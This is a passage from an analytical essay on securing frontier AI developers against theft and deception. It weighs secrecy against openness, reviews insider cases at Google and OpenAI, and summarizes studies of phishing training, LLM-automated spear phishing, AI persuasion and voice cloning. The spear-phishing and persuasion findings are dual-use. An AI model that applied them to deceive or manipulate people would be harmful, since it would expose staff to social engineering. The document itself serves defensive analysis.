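Secrecy can also hide faults from people who would have noticed them. The legal scholar Sudha Setty gives an example in the same H-Diplo and RJISSF roundtable. Three civilians died when an American military plane crashed on a test flight in 1948. Their widows sued, and the government refused to hand over the accident report, claiming it contained military secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this claim without letting even the trial judge read the report in private. When the government declassified the report in the 1990s, it contained no such secrets, only evidence that the plane lacked standard safeguards, which probably contributed to the crash. The military had known this from the start, so secrecy protected it from blame but didn't keep it from learning of the fault.

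Computer security specialists have argued about secrecy for decades, and they distrust "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works will protect it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies their experience to AI. Cryptographers normally publish a cipher and keep only the key secret, so that anyone can look for flaws before people rely on it. An AI company could likewise publish how its safeguards work and let outsiders test them. The comparison is weaker for training methods, because a rival who reads about a better method can use it the same week, whereas reading about a cipher doesn't help anyone decrypt messages.

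The stakes are higher if a system might have goals its developers did not intend. Developers cannot yet read a model's goals directly, and they may be in a hurry to deploy the model. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that secrecy would make a system with unintended goals harder to recognize. It adds that the United States built a vast arsenal of thermonuclear weapons without seriously studying the catastrophe their use would cause, and that secrecy may be part of the reason. The essay leaves open whether these points justify a general presumption against secrecy.

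Kokotajlo thinks secrecy is dangerous, at least for AGI. He expects that the first company to build AGI will conceal it for months while using it to speed up research, because the company's leaders will fear public alarm, competitors and government interference. They will probably tell the White House, whose support would help them deal with any whistleblower. A few dozen people will then have to judge whether the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its makers intended. An equally small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thinks the likeliest result is a superhuman system that these people wrongly believe to be aligned. If the system is aligned, they will hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

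He used to believe the opposite, because he thought openness would drive rivals to race harder and reward whoever cut corners on safety. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

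He proposes partial openness. Companies would keep their weights closed but publish what their best internal systems can do. They would also publish a safety case (a documented argument that a system does not endanger the public) and let employees criticize it without prior approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use internally. The AI Futures Project essay estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking the models and their safety cases.

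Publishing test scores and safety arguments gives a rival little it can use to build a model. Giving ten thousand outsiders access to unreleased models is riskier, because it would expose the models to distillation and give social engineers many more people to deceive. A company could watch known researchers more closely than the general public, but Anthropic's experience with fraudulent accounts suggests that some unauthorized people would still get access. A smaller group might provide much of the scrutiny at less risk.

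Kokotajlo's argument depends heavily on his claim that China will know anyway, but the evidence that Chinese intelligence has penetrated these companies comes mostly from anonymous sources. Even if it has, other American companies and smaller states may not spy as effectively. They would learn things from publicity that they might otherwise have learned months later.

### Defences that a state could still beat

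Some people go further and say that no company can keep out a determined state. Arnold calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to do so alone, and some of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study doubted that anything would stop the best intelligence services. Sceptics conclude that expensive security is wasted, but Arnold concludes that the government should help pay for it and provide what companies can't, such as official vetting and counterintelligence (detecting and defeating spies).

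The sceptics' conclusion would follow only if every theft were a top-priority state operation. Security that fails against an OC5 operation may still stop a crime syndicate, a competitor, a disgruntled employee and most of the world's intelligence services. Even the strongest states can mount only a few OC5 operations, so if a company can withstand OC4 attacks, such a state has to use one of those few on it and forgo another target.

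This protection shrinks if AI becomes every intelligence agency's first priority, as Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness*. Making theft harder would then deter nobody, though it might still slow a theft down. Delay matters more in AI than in most fields because models go out of date so quickly. If a stolen public model puts a rival four months ahead of where it would have been, a defence that delays the theft by four months removes most of the gain. The sceptics' point about obsolescence therefore supports having security even when it is imperfect.

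### The questions in dispute

Six questions separate those who want hardening from those who think theft changes little and those who think secrecy does more harm.

- How often does anyone steal from frontier developers? Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both expect China to succeed, and they draw opposite lessons from it. The commenter who pointed to arXiv thought theft was barely a factor.
- How easily can an outsider deceive the staff? If training and better login systems make deception difficult, a company can reduce its risk considerably without hiding anything from the public or from its own researchers.
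- How much does a theft add to what a rival could get from papers, new hires, open models and distillation? The answer is probably different for weights, for insights and for models that nobody outside has used.
- What do theft and secrecy do to a race? Kokotajlo thinks rivals are already going nearly as fast as they can, so publicity costs little. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had not yet woken up to AGI and would try far harder once it did.
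- Which measures work, and against which kinds of insider and attacker?
- What do the measures cost in slower research, lost staff and safety problems that nobody outside gets to see? Aschenbrenner counts mainly the lost speed, while Wellerstein and Kokotajlo are more worried about the loss of scrutiny.

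## What the known cases show

Only a few public cases are available for estimating how often people steal from frontier developers. A jury has convicted one engineer of stealing from Google, and another engineer is awaiting trial over a recording device at OpenAI. The other cases are lawsuits between employers and a few incidents involving intruders, impostors and an intern.

### Linwei Ding at Google

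Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in May 2019. His job gave him access to confidential material about the data centres where the company trains large AI models. Prosecutors say he copied files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that an updated indictment put the figure above 1,000. The evidence covered more than 2,000 pages.

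The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists designs for Google's own AI chips, software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Hals's *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets*. Ding was not accused of taking model weights. A rival with his files would still have had to get the chips made and train its own models on them.

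While he was copying, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu was trying to recruit him as its chief technology officer. He visited the company in late 2022 and joined its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and told potential backers that it had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, prosecutors say, an intern scanned his Google badge to make it look as if he were at the office.

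Google took about 19 months to discover the copying. According to the original indictment of March 2024, the company noticed another upload Ding made from China in early December 2023. He told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of December, Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the year of uploads. If Ding had stopped in May 2023 and kept his company secret, Google might never have searched that activity.

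In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that he had the Chinese government in mind when he copied the files. Ding did apply to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023, months after the period covered by the charges.

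The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that twelve days earlier he had found the same theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests a professional intelligence operation.

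*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes the targets as his business network. Officials can impose sanctions without proving a crime to a jury, so the sanctions do not restore the espionage counts.

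Accounts of the case often claim more than the surviving convictions support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, describes Ding as convicted of stealing for China's benefit. A Wall Street Journal article from October, which Mint republished, still reported that he gave the material to China. The courts have so far established that he stole from Google while pursuing his own business in China.

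### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors say that on or about 28 September 2026 he hid a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. The thumb-sized device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, according to a Reuters report that CNA published. OpenAI found it on 30 September.

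AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes the complaint's account of how suspicion fell on Alfozan. He had no right to enter the room or attend its meetings, but cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded him near it almost a dozen times in September. The room had no camera, so the company installed one, which filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. He also left a bag unattended in another room. Staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI says it also used its own AI models to trace the device to him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the company dismissed him.

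OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) identifies it as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a small circuit board that any hobbyist can buy. Its data was encrypted, and investigators could not read it when the case began.

The device behind the television was reportedly discovered two days after it was installed, but the recording of executives' meetings had apparently started much earlier. Prosecutors later said that Alfozan had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* relays a Financial Times report that his laptop held more than 160 hours of audio and that a routine check had uncovered the device.

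In November prosecutors alleged that he used AI to transcribe the recordings, sorted the files by date and renamed them by subject. He also uploaded some to Dropbox and photographed a confidential document about a business partnership, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). At least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

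The complaint did not state why Alfozan wanted the recordings or name a sponsor. Later filings focused on his connections. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), prosecutors alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in October. The Financial Times account adds that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's AI work tool, about the company's dealings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. In August and September he was in touch with people at that ministry, including the minister.

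One would expect an informant to have those contacts, but some also have an ordinary explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had celebrated him as a technology pioneer, and the minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco. An ambitious man in that position would know officials and want to hear about his employer's plans for his country. Ambition would not explain secretly recording the company's executives. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

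By late November the prosecutors had not alleged that he did. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors then told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Judge Alex Tse had refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee, but now ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence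 plans to ask for more time.

He could face more serious charges if investigators find that he passed the recordings to someone. So far, there is strong evidence that a recorder was in the room and some evidence that meetings had been leaking for weeks, but it isn't known whether anyone else was listening.

### Employers against each other

Some other accusations come from companies whose staff moved to a competitor. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI. According to its complaint, he copied confidential files about xAI's model, Grok, that July, after accepting the new job, and admitted taking files when the company questioned him in August. According to the Wall Street Journal article, Apple and OpenAI have also been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

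*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by an American intelligence research agency, mentions two older disputes that follow the same pattern. Former Tesla engineers were accused in 2019 of taking code for the company's driver-assistance system to a Chinese employer. Yahoo sued an engineer, Qian Sang, for allegedly taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code.

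These suits are decent evidence that departing engineers sometimes take files with them, since companies can check their own computer logs before they sue. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because a company chooses which former employees to sue, and may want to frighten current employees or slow down a rival. Many civil cases settle before a court decides who is right. The suits also leave out most of what employees take with them, because remembering how a model was trained leaves no trace in the logs.

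The known cases provide even less evidence about spying by governments. An engineer who takes code to a better-paid job harms his old employer, but this usually benefits another company, often one a few miles away. Even a job in China does not by itself show that the Chinese government was involved in the theft. Government involvement was the central issue in Ding's case, and the prosecution could not prove it after two years of investigation and a trial.

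A breach of company rules may not be theft. When OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but not of working for a competitor or a state.

### Intruders, impostors and a saboteur

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and copied details of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. Its sources said the intruder never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. No outside body has confirmed that judgement.

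The incident shows that know-how can leak through staff discussions even when an intruder can't reach the models. Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder got in, so the incident can't be counted as successful social engineering.

The ByteDance case involved sabotage. Reese and colleagues, relying on a Chinese news report that Reuters relayed, say an intern allegedly disrupted the training of a model by altering code without permission, but they note that little information is available. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern for malicious interference, and that rumours about the scale of the damage were greatly exaggerated. If the company's account is right, a very junior person had enough access to spoil other people's work. Sabotage that makes training fail will eventually attract attention, but a hidden flaw in a model that otherwise works may not.

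North Korean operatives have taken a different route by getting hired. Gekker and colleagues describe operatives winning remote IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Some use "laptop farms", where a helper in the United States keeps the employers' laptops switched on so that the worker seems to be in the country. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her Arizona home, to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said she had helped the workers get jobs at 309 American companies.

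These schemes mainly aim to earn wages for the North Korean government. Some of the workers have also stolen data, and in June 2025 the Justice Department said that one scheme had obtained export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Gekker and colleagues do not name any frontier developer among the victims, and an impostor hired to maintain a website would still be far from having access to the model weights. But the cases show that remote hiring can fail hundreds of times before anybody notices, and that a state is already exploiting this weakness.

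| Case | Access | Taken or attempted | How it came out | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Staff engineer | Files on chips and data centres | A later upload and a pitch to investors, 19 months after he began | Trade-secret theft proved, under appeal; espionage counts overturned |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Staff engineer with no right to enter the room | Recordings of dozens of meetings | Room check, at least three weeks after recording allegedly began | Charged with interception; denies it; trial pending |
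| xAI's former engineer | Staff engineer | Files about Grok | xAI questioned him within weeks | Claims in a civil suit |
| Apple and OpenAI | Staff who changed employer | Confidential files | Lawsuits | Claims in civil suits |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Outsider who got in | Staff discussions of technology | Press report more than a year later | Intrusion reported; culprit not publicly known |
| ByteDance | Intern | Sabotage of training | Chinese news report | Company says it dismissed him; extent disputed |
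| North Korean remote workers | Hired under false identities | Wages and some data | Federal investigations | Convictions of helpers; no frontier developer named |

### No confirmed theft of weights

None of these people is known to have taken the weights of a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the known cases from 2026 do not change that finding. Ding's files concerned hardware and the software that runs it, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

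Two leaks come close to insider theft of model weights. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA on an internet forum while Meta was sharing the model with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked an early model. That employee had legitimate access and so fits the definition of an insider threat, as does whoever leaked LLaMA if they also had legitimate access. But both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks provide little evidence about whether a thief could get weights that a developer keeps on its own servers.

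The finding is also limited to thefts that somebody noticed and that the company or a government then confirmed in public. Investors, customers and regulators would react badly to news of a theft, so a company has good reason to keep quiet if the law allows it. So the unverified thefts that insiders described to Gladstone AI could still have happened.

Still, the lack of a confirmed case is somewhat more reassuring for weights than it would be for algorithmic insights, because a company is more likely to notice a huge file leaving its servers than a conversation that reveals an insight.

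### What the cases can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, but not how many other cases there are. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. His case proves that a state has bribed someone at a large technology company. Ding's case proves that an engineer at one of the best-defended companies in the world could copy secret files for a year without being stopped.

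Skilled spies are the most likely to be missing from the known cases. Ding used an account in his own name and promoted his company in public. Whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI put it where a routine check would find it. A spy who passes on secrets only by talking leaves no upload or device to find. Intelligence services have kept good sources hidden for many years. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years, and the public learned about some of the Manhattan Project's Soviet spies only decades after the war.

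Even when someone notices a spy, the public may not hear of it. A company can dismiss the person quietly. Counterintelligence officers may prefer to watch a spy to find out who else is involved, and prosecutors tend to bring the charge they can prove, which may not mention spying. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year, although the company had told all its staff. The true number of thefts is therefore almost certainly higher than the public number, but these reasons don't show by how much.

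A year without a publicly exposed spy is slight evidence against the presence of skilled spies at frontier developers, though some people treat it as a sign that such spies are at work. Suppose ten skilled spies work at these developers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of public exposure in any one year. The chance that a year passes without an exposure is then 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there are no spies.

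How much we can infer from a year with no exposed spies depends on each spy's chance of exposure. If ten spies each had a 50 per cent chance of being exposed in a year, all ten would escape exposure only about one time in a thousand, so a year with no exposures would nearly rule them out. The public record is therefore good evidence against large numbers of clumsy spies but weak evidence against a few excellent ones. Nobody has measured the real chance of exposure, so people who assume different values can draw opposite conclusions from the same record without making an error.

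The same problem makes it impossible to estimate the number of spies from a single arrest. After Alfozan's arrest, the Wall Street Journal quoted Randy Watt, president of a security and threat assessment consultancy: "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." That would mean about one in seven spies is caught. Watt gave no evidence for that rate, and he probably had none, since measuring it would require knowing how many spies have not been caught.

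Even if the rate were right, one arrest would be a poor guide to the number of spies. With seven spies and a one-in-seven chance of catching each, there would be no arrests about a third of the time, and applying Watt's rule would then give an estimate of zero spies. The remark also depends on the man in custody being a spy, which prosecutors have not alleged. A security consultant could reasonably say it to a client who has stopped worrying, but it isn't evidence of how many spies there are.

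The same article opens with a scenario from OpenAI's security training, in which a stranger at a San Francisco playground befriends an employee and turns out to be a spy. The scenario may be realistic, but it is not a known case, and someone who half remembers the article might mistake it for one.

Companies could reduce this uncertainty by having trusted employees try to take marked files or leave recorders in meeting rooms, then measuring how often their defences catch them. A foreign intelligence service might still do much better than employees with a few weeks to prepare.

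### Why nationality is poor evidence

Both engineers in the criminal cases at Google and OpenAI were born abroad, and officials have drawn attention to this. Attorney General Todd Blanche, in his statement on Alfozan's arrest, referred to an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national". According to the Wall Street Journal article, several Trump administration officials consider it a national security weakness that AI companies employ Chinese nationals.

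Two cases are too few to support a conclusion about foreign staff. Even if only half of frontier researchers were born abroad, which is less than the estimate Gladstone AI heard, two researchers picked at random would both be foreign-born a quarter of the time. Investigators may also look harder at foreign staff, and would then catch more of them even if foreign and other staff stole at the same rate.

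If a foreign service could threaten an employee's relatives, that is a reason to offer her help, not evidence that she has done anything wrong. The evidence against Ding was a year of uploads and two companies he had hidden from his employer, while the evidence against Alfozan consists of recordings, camera footage and a bag with his wallet in it. This evidence would be equally incriminating wherever the engineers had been born.

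Many proven spies would have passed a nationality check. Montes was American and Kim Philby was British. Abouammo, who took Saudi money, was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon. The North Korean workers often applied with identities stolen from Americans, so their papers would have satisfied an employer that refused to hire foreigners.

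## How easily staff are deceived, and whether training helps

The known cases provide little evidence of how easily an outsider could deceive a frontier developer's staff. But deception is easier to study than theft, because an employer can send its own staff fake attacks and count how many succeed. Most of these tests use phishing messages, which try to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or typing a password into a fake website.

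### A trial with nearly 20,000 hospital staff

The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees there in 2023. Each employee received one fake email a month, chosen from a set of ten. The organization had randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, people who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page, which was either static text or an interactive exercise, and which either gave general advice or pointed out the warning signs in that email.

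| Group | Average click rate over the ten emails | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8% | none offered |
| General advice, static | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| General advice, interactive | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Advice on the email itself, static | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Advice on the email itself, interactive | 12.1% | 23.5% |

Training reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, and the four formats did about equally well. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. About 10 per cent of staff had clicked on at least one email after one month, and 56 per cent had after eight months.

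A benefit of this size hardly protects an organization when an attacker needs only one person to click. If the attacker emails 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95 per cent at the untrained group's average rate and 92 per cent at the trained groups' rate.

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. Depending on the format, staff closed the page immediately in 37 to 51 per cent of sessions. People who finished an interactive exercise later had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than those in the interactive groups who didn't. But conscientious people may be more likely both to finish an exercise and to check their email carefully. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, since people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. However, finishing a page of text takes much less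 effort than answering every question, so the two formats may have selected different people.

Staff also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier.

The trial counted clicks, but some people who click would still refuse to enter a password. It also didn't measure whether training made staff quicker to report suspicious messages. Faster reporting could matter a lot in a mass attack, because one early report lets the security team warn everyone else, but it would help less against an attacker who writes to a single researcher.

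### Why some studies find larger benefits

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result from a year of simulated attacks with immediate feedback. The share of employees who fell for the attacks dropped from 8.5 per cent in January to 2.8 per cent in August, then settled at about 4.2 per cent. New employees made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks.

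A falling click rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training. In San Diego, switching from the vacation email to the password email would have cut the click rate by more than 90%, even if staff had learned nothing. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* acknowledges that random allocation and statistical adjustment reduced but did not eliminate such problems. Comparing trained staff with untrained staff who receive the same emails in the same months avoids most of these problems.

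Some controlled studies have also found that training helps. In a 2017 field experiment with 355 people, Jensen and colleagues found that teaching people to pause and think about a message worked better than teaching them rules or giving them no training. Many of the other encouraging results come from laboratories, where volunteers may spend 15 minutes on material that a busy employee would close at once.

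Larger workplace trials have been less encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees by Lain and colleagues, in which employees who received training clicked more often than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for the next failure. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

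The design of the training page could still make a difference. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Most of the gap reflected lasting differences between people. But the paper estimates that clicking and then seeing the training page itself raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened. Pages that discussed the emotions an attacker exploits, or urged staff to report suspicious messages, largely removed this effect. The university did not assign pages at random. Every clicker saw one, so the study can't show what would have happened without a page.

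None of these people worked at a frontier developer. AI engineers may recognize a crude fake more often than nurses or lecturers do, but they would also attract attackers willing to spend weeks on one message.

### What AI adds to phishing

Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person, used to take hours of human work. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that researched each target online and wrote the email without human help. They tested it on 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. Ordinary phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. Fully automated emails got 54 per cent, the same as emails written by human experts, and automated emails that a person had improved got 56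 per cent. A journal published the trial in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same click rates.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-thirties to the low seventies. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool's emails drew on details of each recipient's projects and colleagues.

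A far larger trial found a smaller effect. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 people at a university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). The click rate was 3.9 per cent for generic messages, 10.0 per cent for messages that AI had personalized from public web pages, and 24.2 per cent for messages that people had personalized. AI personalization cost about three cents an email. The researchers used only freely available models that they could run on their own machines. According to BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the institute where some of them work, the recipients had already had security training and knew they were in a study. A real attacker with a better model might therefore get more clicks.

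At three cents an email and a 10 per cent click rate, each click costs about 30 cents. This low price matters most to an amateur or a criminal who wants to reach thousands of people. An intelligence service interested in 50 researchers at one company could already pay skilled people to write 50 emails, and in this trial the emails written by people were still more effective.

Czybik and colleagues suggest removing personal information from the web, but their results only partly support this advice. Recipients with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often, so removing some of what is online about a well-known researcher might not protect her much.

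AI-written phishing messages also look less suspicious than many real ones. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated the realism of AI-written emails at 4.17 on average, while another group rated examples from an anti-phishing organization's collection at 3.77. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious participants found it. However, participants knew the emails were part of a study and may be less careful in their own inboxes.

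The same models can also help defenders detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, examine 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It identified 97 per cent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that wrongly flagged one in ten would still make no mistakes on 18 emails about 15 per cent of the time. That error rate would make the filter unusable for a company that handles thousands of messages a day.

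### What persuasion experiments show about betrayal

An attacker may want someone to change her mind or do a favour rather than click a link. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by a team from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. The team published it in June and later added a follow-up from September.

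In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI's strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but AI still shifted opinion by about 4 points more than they did.

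In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

AI apparently won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. AI limited to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. An AI agent impersonating a colleague would need similar limits, because a long, instant reply would give it away. It could still be as persuasive as an expert debater in many conversations at once, which no human recruiter can do.

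These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to betray an employer. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they could change their minds about a policy without losing anything. The donors risked at most a pound, which they had just received. An employee already has reasons to be loyal, and if she passes on secrets she risks losing her job and friendships, and possibly going to prison.

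The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the same conversations, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A recruiter who stays in contact for months might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations on the same subject.

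The results are more relevant to the early stages of recruitment. According to Sella Nevo, a recruiter begins with minor favours, and a small donation resembles one. AI might also strengthen a belief that an employee already holds. False claims may work as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were wrong.

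### Cloned voices, false faces and invented applicants

Email trials don't cover attacks by phone. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people recordings of real voices and AI copies. Listeners judged a copy to be the same person as the original about 80 per cent of the time, and recognized an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. They were listening for differences, and an employee answering a call from her manager probably wouldn't be.

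Attackers already use such copies. The FBI warned in May 2025 that someone was impersonating senior American officials with text messages and AI-generated voice messages. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference in which, according to the police, every other participant was fake. These incidents show that the technique can work, but not how often it fails.

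A company can reduce this risk without relying on staff to detect a fake voice. It can require them to call back on a number already in the company directory before they act on any request for money, access or confidential files, so that even a perfect imitation isn't enough. But the rule fails if an executive in a hurry can tell staff to skip it, because an impostor will also claim to be in a hurry.

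Impersonation can also get someone hired. In April 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that one of its researchers, who had no experience of image manipulation, had created a false face for live video interviews in 70 minutes on an old computer. In a Gartner survey of 3,000 job candidates published that year, 6 per cent admitted to posing as someone else in an interview or having someone else pose as them. Most of them presumably wanted a job and not secrets, but the North Korean workers who got remote jobs under false identities exploited the same weakness. Meeting candidates in person before granting them access prevents them from using a false face, but it doesn't stop a spy who applies under her own name.

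### What OpenAI tells its staff

OpenAI also tries to prepare employees for approaches outside the office. The playground spy is one of several scenarios in its training, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in October 2026. People familiar with the sessions said company leaders also warn of strangers who offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce employees. In one cautionary tale, foreign spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he declined, they sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man.

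OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. It repeats this advice often, including on its internal Slack. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

The article doesn't report any test of whether the warnings work. Phishing trials are only indirect evidence, because judging a strange email is different from judging a friendly parent at a playground. The finding that reminders helped about as much as lessons gives some support to frequent Slack messages, but the people studied knew their employer might soon test them again.

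Recognizing a spy is hard mainly because spies are so rare. Suppose one in 10,000 strangers who ask an employee about her work is a spy, and she wrongly suspects only one in 100 of the others. She will then suspect about 100 innocent people for every spy she meets, and will probably stop being suspicious or stop making friends.

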